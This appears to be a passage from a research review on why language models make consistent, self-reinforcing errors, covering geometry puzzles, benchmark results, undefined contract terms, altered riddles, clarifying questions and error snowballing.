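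The post sampled three models four times each. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by the same author, retested them along with Grok 4. Grok's developer, xAI, commissioned that evaluation.

| Model | Correct in the first test | Correct in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini-high (OpenAI) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 1 of 4 | 3 of 10 |
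| Grok 4 (xAI) | not tested | 6 of 10 |

These are all 2025 models, and newer ones have since overtaken them. In the first test, ten of the eleven wrong answers were the triangular bipyramid, as were all four of Grok 4's wrong answers in the retest. The other wrong answer in the first test came from o3, which said the result was another tetrahedron. It seemed to glue all four corners of one tetrahedron to those of the other.

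Gemini's answers are the most useful for working out what went wrong. The wrong answer with correct coordinates did not account for four of the points lying in one plane. The correct answer was similar up to that point, but then included a check for merged faces. When the prompt asked for the number of faces instead of a description of the solid, Gemini answered correctly in three of four runs, but four runs are too few to rule out luck.

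### Three cylinders

Models from 2026 made a similar mistake on a packing problem. Three cylinders, each of length 2 and radius $R$, have to fit without intersecting inside a cube with sides of length 2, and each has to line up with some axis of the cube. The question is how large $R$ can be.

$R$ can reach about 0.5087 if all three cylinders are parallel. The obvious arrangement, with one cylinder along each axis, only allows $R = 1/2$. It seems impossible to improve because the cylinders touch one another and the faces of the cube, but the problem doesn't require three different axes.

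To prove this, suppose two of the cylinders point in different directions, one running left to right and the other front to back. Each spans the whole cube, so one has to pass above the other. Each takes up a height of $2R$ and the cube is only 2 high, so $4R \le 2$ and $R$ can't exceed 1/2.

If all three are parallel, only their circular ends matter, and the problem becomes fitting three circles into a 2 × 2 square. The centres have to stay at least $R$ from the sides, which confines them to a smaller square with sides of $2 - 2R$, and they have to be at least $2R$ apart. The largest equilateral triangle that fits in a square has sides √6 − √2 times as long as the square's, or about 1.035 times. So

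$$2R = (\sqrt6 - \sqrt2)(2 - 2R), \qquad R = \frac{\sqrt6 - \sqrt2}{1 + \sqrt6 - \sqrt2} \approx 0.5087$$

Rabdology's blog post *The Three-Cylinders Problem* describes giving this problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, Claude 4.6 Opus and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro. Three of the four got it wrong. Gemini's failure is the strangest because it found the better answer and then rejected it. It worked out the limit of 1/2 for perpendicular cylinders, then wrote code to test whether the cylinders could all be parallel. The code gave 0.5087, which Gemini noted was larger. Over the next several thousand tokens, it argued its way back to 1/2, which it called "elegant" and "incredibly beautiful".

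Rabdology concludes that the model preferred beauty to truth. The text also fits a more ordinary explanation, that Gemini was guessing what the problem's author had in mind. It wrote that "aligned with some axis" must mean a different axis for each cylinder, and described 1/2 as "the most likely interpretation". Problems written for students often have neat answers, so elegance is weak evidence of what an author intended. It shouldn't have outweighed the wording, which Gemini had already noted allows parallel cylinders. On either explanation, Gemini could do the geometry but answered a different question from the one it was given.

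As with the pyramid, checking the wrong answer by itself doesn't reveal the mistake. The three perpendicular cylinders fit, they don't overlap, and none of them can grow. The mistake shows only when someone compares this arrangement with a different one.

### Two phrases with one meaning

In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, Davis (2025) tested o3 and o4-mini-high on problems meant to be easy but slightly unusual. One was about a satellite that orbits over both poles. At 1 pm it is heading south, directly above a point at latitude 40 degrees north. The models had to work out when it would next cross the plane that contains that circle of latitude.

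A high satellite directly above 40 degrees north is far from the plane of that latitude, even though "directly above" the line and "in the plane" sound alike. The plane cuts horizontally through the globe and extends into space well to the south of the satellite. With the figures in the problem, the satellite crosses the plane roughly 80 minutes later, when it is above a point about 8 degrees north. Someone who takes both phrases to mean "directly above" will wait for the satellite to return over 40 degrees north, which takes more than ten hours.

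Both models missed the distinction, and so did o4-mini-high with web search. They were consistent, taking both phrases to mean "directly above" with the original wording and both to mean the plane when Davis added the Earth's radius and the satellite's height. After that mistake, the answer would be wrong even if every later step were correct.

A chatbot that starts from a wrong definition can give consistent but wrong answers to many related questions. *When AI Teaches Geometry Wrong* (2025) examined 582 answers that six chatbots gave to questions about basic geometric concepts, in Czech and English. All six confused a circle, which is only the curve, with a disk, which includes the area inside. Suppose a small circle sits inside a larger one without touching it. The circles have no points in common but the disks do, so a chatbot that treats circles as disks will reason correctly to the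 wrong conclusion that the circles intersect. The study found that the chatbots systematically misclassified intersections.

These examples show that coherent errors occur in geometry, but people chose them because they were striking. Davis's three test subjects got between 65% and 83% of the 20 problems right, and most of their mistakes were ones a person might make.

### How often wrong answers repeat

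Larger studies give a better idea of how common such errors are. In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 158 school problems, each written in three equivalent forms. For example, a problem might ask for the area of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12, which is 30 in every form. The Euclidean form gives the lengths of those sides, the coordinate form gives the positions of the corners, and the vector form gives two arrows along the sides, which the solver has to combine with an operation called the cross product.

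Most models did worst on the vector form. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 60% of the problems right in Euclidean form and 46% in vector form. Comparing those two forms, it got 25 problems right only in Euclidean form and 4 only in vector form. The most likely reason is that the Euclidean solution is a single multiplication, while the vector solution takes a string of subtractions and multiplications, each of which can go wrong. Models often stated the correct vector formula and then got a sign wrong, so the gap comes mostly from algebra errors.

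The problems that a model got wrong in all three forms are more informative about coherent errors. If the mistakes were slips, the three wrong answers would usually differ. The last column below shows the problems where a model gave the same answer in every form, minus those it got right in every form.

| Model | Right in all three forms | Wrong in all three forms | Same wrong answer in all three |
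|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 61 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 105 | 28 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 | 53 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 53 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 111 | 9 |

When Llama 3.1 8B, a small and weak model, failed every form of a problem, it nearly always gave different wrong answers. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to every form on 56 of 61 such problems. This fits the earlier suggestion that a larger share of errors becomes coherent as models improve.

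The GPT-5.2 figure may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key, because a good model would give the same correct answer three times and be marked wrong each time. Such mistakes can't explain the whole figure, since GPT-OSS 20B got at least 33 of those 61 problems right in at least one form. But it is odd that a small open model beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin on school geometry.

A second experiment in the same study adds to the doubt. Jawandhia and colleagues told six models to rewrite each problem in Euclidean form before solving it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on vector problems rose from 45% to 97%. They take this as evidence that the models could already solve the problems and had failed because of the form. However, Gemini's score on the Euclidean problems, which needed no rewriting, also rose, from 58% to 95%. Something else in the set-up must have helped, perhaps the extra step of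 working. In the published figures, models also got more problems right in all three forms than they answered identically in all three, which is impossible if both measures treat equivalent answers alike. The gap between forms in the first experiment is believable, since each model's answers were graded the same way on every form, but the share of repeated wrong answers needs a cleaner study.

Not all geometric mistakes are coherent. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) tests models on 22 kinds of task that require an answer a program can check, such as a list of coordinates or a sequence of moves. Without tools, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34.9%. Another model sorted the failures into five types. In 68% of Sonnet's failures, each part looked reasonable but the whole broke a requirement. GPT-5.2 more often gave up or returned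 an empty answer.

In one of these tasks, a model has to divide a square into a required set of polygons by drawing two lines. One attempt drew valid lines and correctly counted the faces and applied Euler's formula, but one piece had four sides instead of the required five. The attempt had used the formula to confirm the number of pieces, which doesn't determine their shapes.

A reader could find this conflict by comparing the drawing with the request, so it is closer to Wentworth's bag of photographs than to a coherent error. The same is true of joining scattered points into triangles so that no point falls inside the circle through any triangle's corners. GPT-5.2 scored 16% on this task without tools and 64% with a Python interpreter and web search, since standard software does the calculation.

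### When the problem is a picture

The problems about tetrahedra and cylinders used only text, so the models that failed them can't have misread a diagram. Many spatial tests use pictures, and a model can fail those because it misreads the picture or because it can't reason about what the picture shows.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand Space?*, tried to reduce the first problem by using 2,000 school questions with plain line drawings. One type gives two views of an object and asks for the third. GPT-5 scored 58.5%, the best of 16 models, while students averaged 96.3%. They sorted the models' errors into six types:

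| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Gaps or inconsistencies in the reasoning | 34.4% |
| Breaking the rules for drawing solids, such as which edges are visible | 33.0% |
| Misreading a top, side or front view | 12.6% |
| Missing or inventing a part of the object | 10.5% |
| Getting relative sizes wrong | 7.2% |
| Failing to combine several clues into a conclusion | 2.3% |

Misread views and missing or invented parts are the error types most likely to come from poor perception, and together they make up less than a quarter of the errors. Perception errors are hard to separate from rule errors, though, because a model that perceives an edge in the wrong place may then break a drawing rule. Some of the scores also look like artifacts of the grading. GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on calculating properties of shapes, while the much smaller Llama3-8B scored 9.3%.

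*NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 45 models on 2,500 elementary geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on a line or which of two triangles is larger. The models had to answer without reasoning first. Each question was given as text with coordinates, as a picture of labelled dots, and as a picture with the lines drawn in. The best model scored about 65%. People working from the dots scored about 74.5% on the multiple-choice questions.

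Drawing the lines made a big difference to some models. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had to judge whether three points lie on a line, its accuracy was 51% (about chance) with only the dots shown and 100% with the line drawn. It apparently couldn't infer the line from the dots alone. The tetrahedra problem needs the same check in three dimensions.

Models that accept pictures use a component called a vision encoder to turn each picture into numbers. Abdullaeva and colleagues left a standard encoder unchanged and trained a very simple classifier on its output. The classifier got 93% of yes-or-no questions right from full pictures and 73% from dots. So the encoder captures much of the geometry, and a chatbot that fails may not be using that information. The comparison favors the classifier, which was trained on thousands of examples of these exact questions. The models are also old,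 and the test measures snap judgment, which someone with pencil and paper doesn't need.

*PolyComp* (Patel, 2026) tests newer models on solids made of small cubes. A model sees a target solid from two angles and has to pick which of four pairs of pieces could form it. Patel made the wrong options by moving one cube or replacing a piece with its mirror image. This keeps the number of cubes correct, so counting them doesn't help, just as Euler's formula doesn't help with the pyramid. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.0%, Claude Fable 5 39.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

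Those are poor scores for leading models, but the test was built to be hard. GPT-5.5 had already got 100 of its 120 problems wrong and had solved the other 20 slowly. Patel also didn't measure how well people do on the test. The results don't show whether the models misread the picture or reasoned badly about it. Splitting the single picture into several raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 45.0% to 53.3%, which suggests that misreading is part of the problem, but the difference could be chance. Patel proposes asking models to write down the position of every cube before they choose an answer. If scores jumped when the models received the correct positions as text, most of the failure would come from misreading the picture.

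Models do much better on spatial questions written as text. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* tested 16 models on 80 written questions about placing, turning and arranging objects in three dimensions. GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%, more than twice its score on the cube pictures. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is large enough that difficulty interpreting images probably explains a good part of the failures on pictures.

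### Why models settle on the wrong shape

One explanation for the mistakes with the bipyramid and the perpendicular cylinders, which poor sight can't explain, is that models have no picture of space to reason with. Epoch AI found that Grok 4 and competing models use coordinates wherever a person would use spatial intuition. For example, one competition problem is to find where the curve $y = x^2 - 4$ crosses a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees. A person can notice that the crossing point lies on a line of symmetry, which leaves an easy equation. But models rotate the formula, substitute one equation into the other, and solve the resulting fourth-degree equation.

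They do get the right answer, though, and coordinates aren't obviously an inferior kind of picture. A full set of coordinates determines every fact about a solid, so Gemini could have derived all its statements about the pyramid from those coordinates. It would then have met the definition of understanding a situation as having one model that all the answers come from. Gemini had the coordinates but didn't use them for its statements about the faces. This and the scores on Snap's questions make the lack of a spatial model a poor explanation for the leading models' mistakes, at least when the problem is given as text.

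Another explanation is a missing check. Gluing two tetrahedra together doesn't usually merge any faces, so a solver has to think to check whether any have merged. Epoch AI has some good evidence for this from a problem without geometry. A firm has to deliver 80 flagstones that weigh 75 pounds each, using trucks that carry 2,000 pounds. It needs four trucks, because each truck holds only 26 whole flagstones and three hold only 78. A solver who just divides the total weight of 6,000 pounds by 2,000 would answer three.

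Counting flagstones takes no spatial intuition, yet the models did about as well on it as on the tetrahedra. o4-mini-high got the flagstones right 0 times out of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro 3 times, and Grok 4 all 10 times. On the tetrahedra they scored 0, 3 and 6. With only three models, the similarity could be a coincidence, but it suggests that both problems test whether a model rechecks an answer that looks right.

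In a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a snail has to cross a grid with one hidden monster in almost every row and at most one in each column. Grok 4 often gave the correct number of attempts, three, but with a strategy that doesn't work. The snail uses two attempts to find the monsters in neighbouring columns, then zigzags between them. If the monsters are diagonally next to each other, there is no gap to zigzag through. Grok 4 gave no valid solution in ten runs.

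Gemini 3.1 Pro made the check in the cylinder problem but rejected its result, so a missing check doesn't explain that error. In the cylinder, tetrahedron and flagstone problems, the wrong answer is one that would be right in a typical problem of the same kind. Glued tetrahedra usually make a bipyramid, problems about three axes usually use all three, and dividing the total weight by the capacity usually gives the number of trucks. A preference for the typical case also explains why the wrong answers are so alike. Bad arithmetic would have produced varied answers, but Gemini, Grok 4 and the two OpenAI models gave 15 wrong answers whose content is known, and 14 were the same bipyramid.

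A model that prefers the typical case takes its answer from that case, and without a check it keeps the answer even when it is wrong. Following the typical case is a sensible habit, since by definition it is usually right. People do it too, including the author who set the flagstones problem, whose first answer was wrong.

Falling back on a typical answer doesn't explain every mistake. The cube puzzles have no typical answer, and neither do two of Snap's questions that all 16 models failed. In one, models had to give the direction for a character to sidestep left, and many gave the direction for right. They had taken the cross product of two vectors in the wrong order, which reverses the result. A question that every model fails may itself be flawed, and the scoring program did reject some answers to this group of questions for leaving out a required step. But Snap also found that more reasoning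 didn't raise models' scores on an earlier run of the test. If a model starts with left and right swapped, its later steps can all be consistent with that mistake, so more reasoning may not reveal it.

By contrast, more reasoning helped a great deal on Vira and Harris's simplest tasks. GPT-5.2's score rose from 4% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens to 76% with about 33,000, then stopped improving. More reasoning probably helps when a model still has steps to carry out, but does little when it started from the wrong assumption.

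A fairer test of the preference for typical cases would pair each trick problem with a nearly identical one whose typical answer is correct. For example, two equal regular tetrahedra joined at a face do form a triangular bipyramid. A model that checks whether faces merge would get both problems right. One that always follows the typical case would answer "bipyramid" both times, and one that had only learned to expect a trick would get the tetrahedra problem wrong.

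## How a model misreads a task: missing definitions and familiar wording

Many coherent errors seem to start when the model mistakes the task for a similar, more familiar one. The rest of the answer then follows from that misreading. A triangular bipyramid and three trucks, for example, are both correct answers to problems slightly different from the ones the models received. Sometimes the text lacks the fact that makes the task unusual, and sometimes the model answers the familiar version even though the fact is there.

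### Words with a local meaning

Contracts, technical manuals and online communities often give ordinary words special meanings. To many gamers, a "tank" is someone who absorbs the enemy's attacks to protect teammates. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested what models do with such words when the definition is elsewhere in the document.

A real distribution agreement provides a good example of how a missing definition can mislead a model. One clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which the agreement defines as the names in Exhibit A. The clause therefore doesn't require the distributor to report another company's use of a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit, though the usual meaning of "trademarks" suggests that it does. When asked whether the distributor must report such a name, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered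 incorrectly when it saw only the clause and correctly when it also saw the definition.

Wu and Xiao explain that people leave out what they expect their readers to know. The lawyer who drafted the reporting clause assumed that readers would have the definitions. A language model shares little with the lawyer beyond general usage, so it relies on the ordinary meanings of words. The problem is worse when software searches a long document and gives the model only a few passages. In the contract tests, these searches found the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

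To measure the effect, researchers made up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked multiple-choice questions about it without giving the definitions.

| Class of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong answers | GPT-6-astra, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

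Common words with new meanings caused more errors than invented words, which suggests that the models were using the old meanings rather than struggling with unfamiliar words. On a larger set of questions, DeepSeek's error rate for common words with new meanings was 36%, still the highest of the three conditions. DeepSeek and GPT-6-astra also tended to miss the same questions. DeepSeek missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

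Asking again often didn't correct a wrong answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong on its first answer, and on 93 of those (41%) it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. On another 61, all ten samples were right. This is odd because the first answer was meant to be the model's most likely one, so the correct answer should have had a probability of at most a half, and ten correct samples in a row should happen less than once in a thousand tries. Hidden reasoning or some other difference between the runs might explain this, but it makes the 41% figure less reliable.

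Wu and Xiao also checked whether the model's behaviour gave any warning of its errors. They scored each warning sign by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Disagreement among DeepSeek's samples and low stated confidence both scored about 0.62. On common words with new meanings, disagreement scored 0.56 and low confidence 0.46, both close to guessing.

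A model's confidence can be more useful once it has the definition. The confidence that Jev, a TypeSafe AI model, reports with each answer scored 0.64 without definitions and 0.82 with summaries of them. Jev also made far fewer errors with the summaries, so the two scores are based on different sets of mistakes.

Definitions from the source corrected most of the errors on the made-up vocabulary. A model can sometimes find the right option by matching words, so the table of DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy has a separate column for questions where no option stood out by sharing words with the definition.

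| What the model received | All 761 questions | 180 questions without matching words |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 70% | 62% |
| The source's definition | 97% | 91% |
| Another model's summary of the source | 95% | 88% |
| Its own explanation, written without the source | 71% | 54% |

The model's own explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Asking a model to define its terms before it answers therefore does little good if the meaning it needs is in a document it hasn't seen.

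Real contracts were harder. On 1,500 contract questions, definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 79% to 84%. With them, the model corrected about half of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously got right. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and one question depended on a redacted exhibit. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, the original definitions raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. Wu and Xiao built the two sets differently, so the share of errors corrected in the first set may not hold for contracts in general.

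The answer keys are the study's main weakness, because models drafted them. Two other models checked 20 questions from each source. Both supported the key on 18 of the made-up vocabulary questions and 13 of the contract questions, but on only 3 of the questions from Reddit glossaries and 5 of those from a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation. An author then reviewed 27 questions, mostly disputed ones, and found 14 invalid or unsupported. Even the answer about Trademarks is arguable, since a confusingly similar name can count as misuse of a listed one. The results on the made-up vocabulary are the most reliable, but they don't show how often people's real questions depend on a missing definition.

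### Following a definition and noticing that one is missing

Strong models are very good at following definitions, but they might still not notice when they need one. Wu and Xiao used 1,244 human-written questions that state a new meaning for a word. (An invented example is "in this puzzle, a dozen means ten".) GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it only 63.0% of the time, so not every recent model does this reliably.

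The evidence on whether the models noticed special meanings is indirect, because they had to pick one of four options and couldn't ask a question, decline to answer or search the rest of the document. A model that detected a possible special meaning could show it only by reporting low confidence or by changing its answer between samples. These warning signs were weak, which suggests that DeepSeek rarely detected one, but they don't show what it would have done if it could have asked.

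### Familiar puzzles with the trick removed

When a question contains everything needed to answer it, a missing definition can't explain a mistake. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, because Monday is the next day.

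This design is much the same as that of the paired tetrahedra problems suggested earlier. A solver who thinks about the content should get both versions right, while one who reacts to riddle-like wording will find a trick in both.

| Solver | Original riddles, correct | Altered riddles, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% |
| Average of nine models | 85% | 51% |
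| 100 people | 51% | 81% |

In 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the riddle had a trick when it didn't. Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, two of the models completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong.

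The models answered without reasoning mode and had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the test measures their immediate responses. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, and those people might well have given the original answer too. Some altered riddles are also strange questions. The answer to "What do you call a fly with wings?" is "a fly", and it is reasonable to expect a less obvious answer. Still, people were asked the same questions and mostly took them at face value.

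*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that familiar wording causes the mistakes. In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some work. Malek and colleagues changed 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle easy because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, turning them all maroon.

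OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer to the easy version but used an argument from the hard one. It calculated a remainder that never changes, found that the remainder didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that such an island was possible. But failing to rule something out doesn't prove that it can happen, and o1 never mentioned the pairing.

Malek and colleagues simplified 97 puzzles in this way. For 64 of them, they also produced a version with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams. All nine models they tested did better on the new versions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o3's from 75% to 80%. Models wrote the new versions, so some may have been clearer, but that is unlikely to explain why every model improved. The original wording must have caused some of the failures.

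A model can also take in an unusual condition and then discard it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits so that the first pair was "permanently infertile". A reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growing population. Another problem included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model treated the statement as a typo.

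Jang and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, on altered competition problems. QwQ recognized the changed condition more often, in 82% of attempts compared with 76%. But among the attempts where a model recognized it, QwQ got only 49% right, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance, though a second set of problems showed the same pattern. These are older models, but following a new meaning for one word may still be much easier than following a condition that turns a famous problem into a different one.

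### Everyday questions and sentence patterns

The familiar task can be an everyday question rather than a famous puzzle. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a Mastodon user who asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives similar answers from Gemini and DeepSeek, each with three reasons for walking. The reasons may well be good ones for a 50-metre trip, and they are consistent with the advice.

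*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested how models weigh distance against the need to bring the car. It measured $\log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$, which is positive when a model prefers walking, in seven models at varying distances, first for a trip to a car wash and then for a trip to a coffee shop. Someone who understands that the car has to be at the car wash would drive there at any distance, so the car wash score should not change with distance. But every model's score changed with distance much as it did for the coffee shop, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The models seem to have treated the need for the car as one consideration among several, when it should have decided the answer. At 100 metres, the short distance outweighed that need in six of the seven models.

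**Grammar can be a cue too.** In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained small models on facts from Wikipedia, always putting each kind of fact in the same sentence pattern. When they replaced key words with opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. With random words, the models did so only 13% to 24% of the time. Zewe's MIT News article on the study reports that a model might answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because it has the same grammar as "Where is Paris located?". That example is closer to the random-word test, where the models usually didn't give the original answer.

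Moving a fact into another topic's sentence pattern cut accuracy from over 90% to between 40% and 51%. This shows that the models had tied patterns to topics, but their training strongly encouraged this. The sentences linked two things without specifying how they were related, so the pattern was one of the few clues to which fact would answer the question.

The evidence is weaker for models that Shaib and colleagues didn't train. GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short texts with 69% accuracy when the sentence pattern counted as familiar and 36% when it didn't. But a pattern counted as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some of the gap comes from the definition. Shaib and colleagues call the result speculative because they don't know what GPT-4o's training data contained. They also tested no reasoning models. It is plausible that sentence patterns mislead large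 models, but this study doesn't show that they often do.

### Whether models ask

A model that notices a gap in a request can ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, the models requested clarification at most about 5% of the time, and even less often when they also received passages from Wikipedia.

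Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't say so. That is partly right, but the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they sometimes say "ambiguous" just because someone raises the possibility. The instructions also asked for an answer, which discouraged the models from asking questions. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

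Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found similar behaviour in newer systems, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. They studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The researchers removed a limit on scope, a technical term or a stated preference from each question. For example, a question about home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic might lose its mention of the pandemic. The agents usually went ahead without mentioning the gap. When they did mention it, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on.

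The resulting reports met the original need less well, especially when the scope or a technical term was missing, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A reader who checked every citation would therefore find little sign that the report answered a different question. The agents took their search terms less from the user's question and more from outside both the question and the documents found so far, which suggests that they supplied the missing information from what they had learned in training.

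Some drop in score was inevitable because Wen and colleagues graded the reports against details that the agents never saw. It is more telling that the agents rarely asked for those details. Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of four comparisons, scores dropped more for reports that stated an assumption than for reports where the agent noticed nothing missing, perhaps because the agents noticed only the worst gaps.

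Language models are usually reluctant to ask clarifying questions, but training can change this. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removed some of the details from descriptions of images and rewarded models for asking questions that helped recover what the person wanted. The models learned to ask more useful questions, and the improvement carried over to real users. So the reluctance probably comes at least partly from what developers reward, and isn't a fixed limit of language models.

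### Whether a person would do better

A person who saw only the reporting clause might also get the Trademarks question wrong, so it may seem unfair to blame a model for doing so. Nobody can work out the contents of Exhibit A from a clause that doesn't mention it, and it is sensible to use a word's ordinary meaning when nothing suggests a special one. A person might not ask for clarification either, since *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording, while models sometimes did.

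The objection is a good reason not to treat every error in Wu and Xiao's study as a failure of understanding. It doesn't apply to the altered riddles or the car wash question, which contain what the solver needs. It is also weaker for contracts than it first appears, because contracts usually capitalise the terms they define. A lawyer who sees "Trademarks" with a capital T in the middle of a sentence knows there is probably a definition to look up. Someone with no legal training might miss that clue.

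Wu and Xiao tested no human readers, so their study can't settle the matter. A better comparison would give lawyers, laypeople and models the same excerpts and let them either answer or accept a small penalty to see the definition. Some questions would use words in their ordinary sense, so that always asking would be a poor strategy. The main measure would be how much more often each group asks when the definition matters than when it doesn't. If models did as well as lawyers on this measure, the errors in the original study would mostly be due to the missing text and the lack of any way to ask. If they did worse than laypeople, critics would have good evidence that models miss gaps that people notice. The results on clarifying questions suggest that models would ask too rarely unless they were clearly told they could.

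## How a model builds on a mistake it has already made

If a model misreads a request and doesn't ask for clarification, everything it writes after its first wrong sentence has to fit both the request and the mistake.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict more mistakes after the first, because text that contains one mistake tends to contain others. Similarly, someone who finds a wrong sum at the top of a page of homework will expect more further down, because the pupil is probably careless. When the model makes a mistake of its own, its text starts to look like a careless author's, so a likely continuation includes more mistakes.

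An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that half of all authors get 1% of their steps wrong, the other half get 20% wrong, and a model predicts their work perfectly. Before any steps appear, it gives an error a probability of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20) = 0.105$$

Now suppose the first step is wrong. Careless authors make 20 errors for every one that careful authors make, so the author is careless with probability 20/21, or about 95%. The chance that the next step is also wrong is then

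$$\tfrac{20}{21}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{21}(0.01) \approx 0.191$$

After one error, the chance of another rises from 10.5% to about 19%. After ten correct steps, the chance of an error falls to about 3%, but if the eleventh step is wrong, the chance of an error on the twelfth rises to about 14%.

These are all good predictions about the authors. But when someone uses the model to do the work, it makes mistakes at the rate it predicts for the author.

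The toy example leaves out a lot. Real authors sometimes notice their mistakes, so an error also makes a correction more likely. A real model may be unable to tell that a step is wrong, in which case the step gives it no evidence about the author. The later stages of training also reward correct answers, which should make the model less likely to imitate careless people.

The toy model also predicts only that errors will become more frequent, but in a coherent error the mistakes must also agree with one another. This agreement has a simpler explanation: even a careful author who has written that a conference lasts seven days will multiply the daily rate by seven, and a language model that predicts such authors will do the same.

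### Defending a wrong first answer

Good evidence from older models supports the idea that prediction shapes how models do other tasks. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It got 51% of messages right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. They argue that unlikely answers are harder for models, not that models can't do such tasks, and they don't cover the later stages of training.

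Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens after a wrong answer by putting 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave reasons. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

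ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong, and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. In separate conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had used to support its wrong answers, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because the first mistake leads to others that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

In the test with primes, a model that just tended to say "no" would appear to snowball, because the wrong first answer and the right answer to every follow-up question were always "no". But that tendency can't explain the results on the flight questions, where the wrong first answer was "yes" and GPT-4 still rejected the invented connections in 94% of cases.

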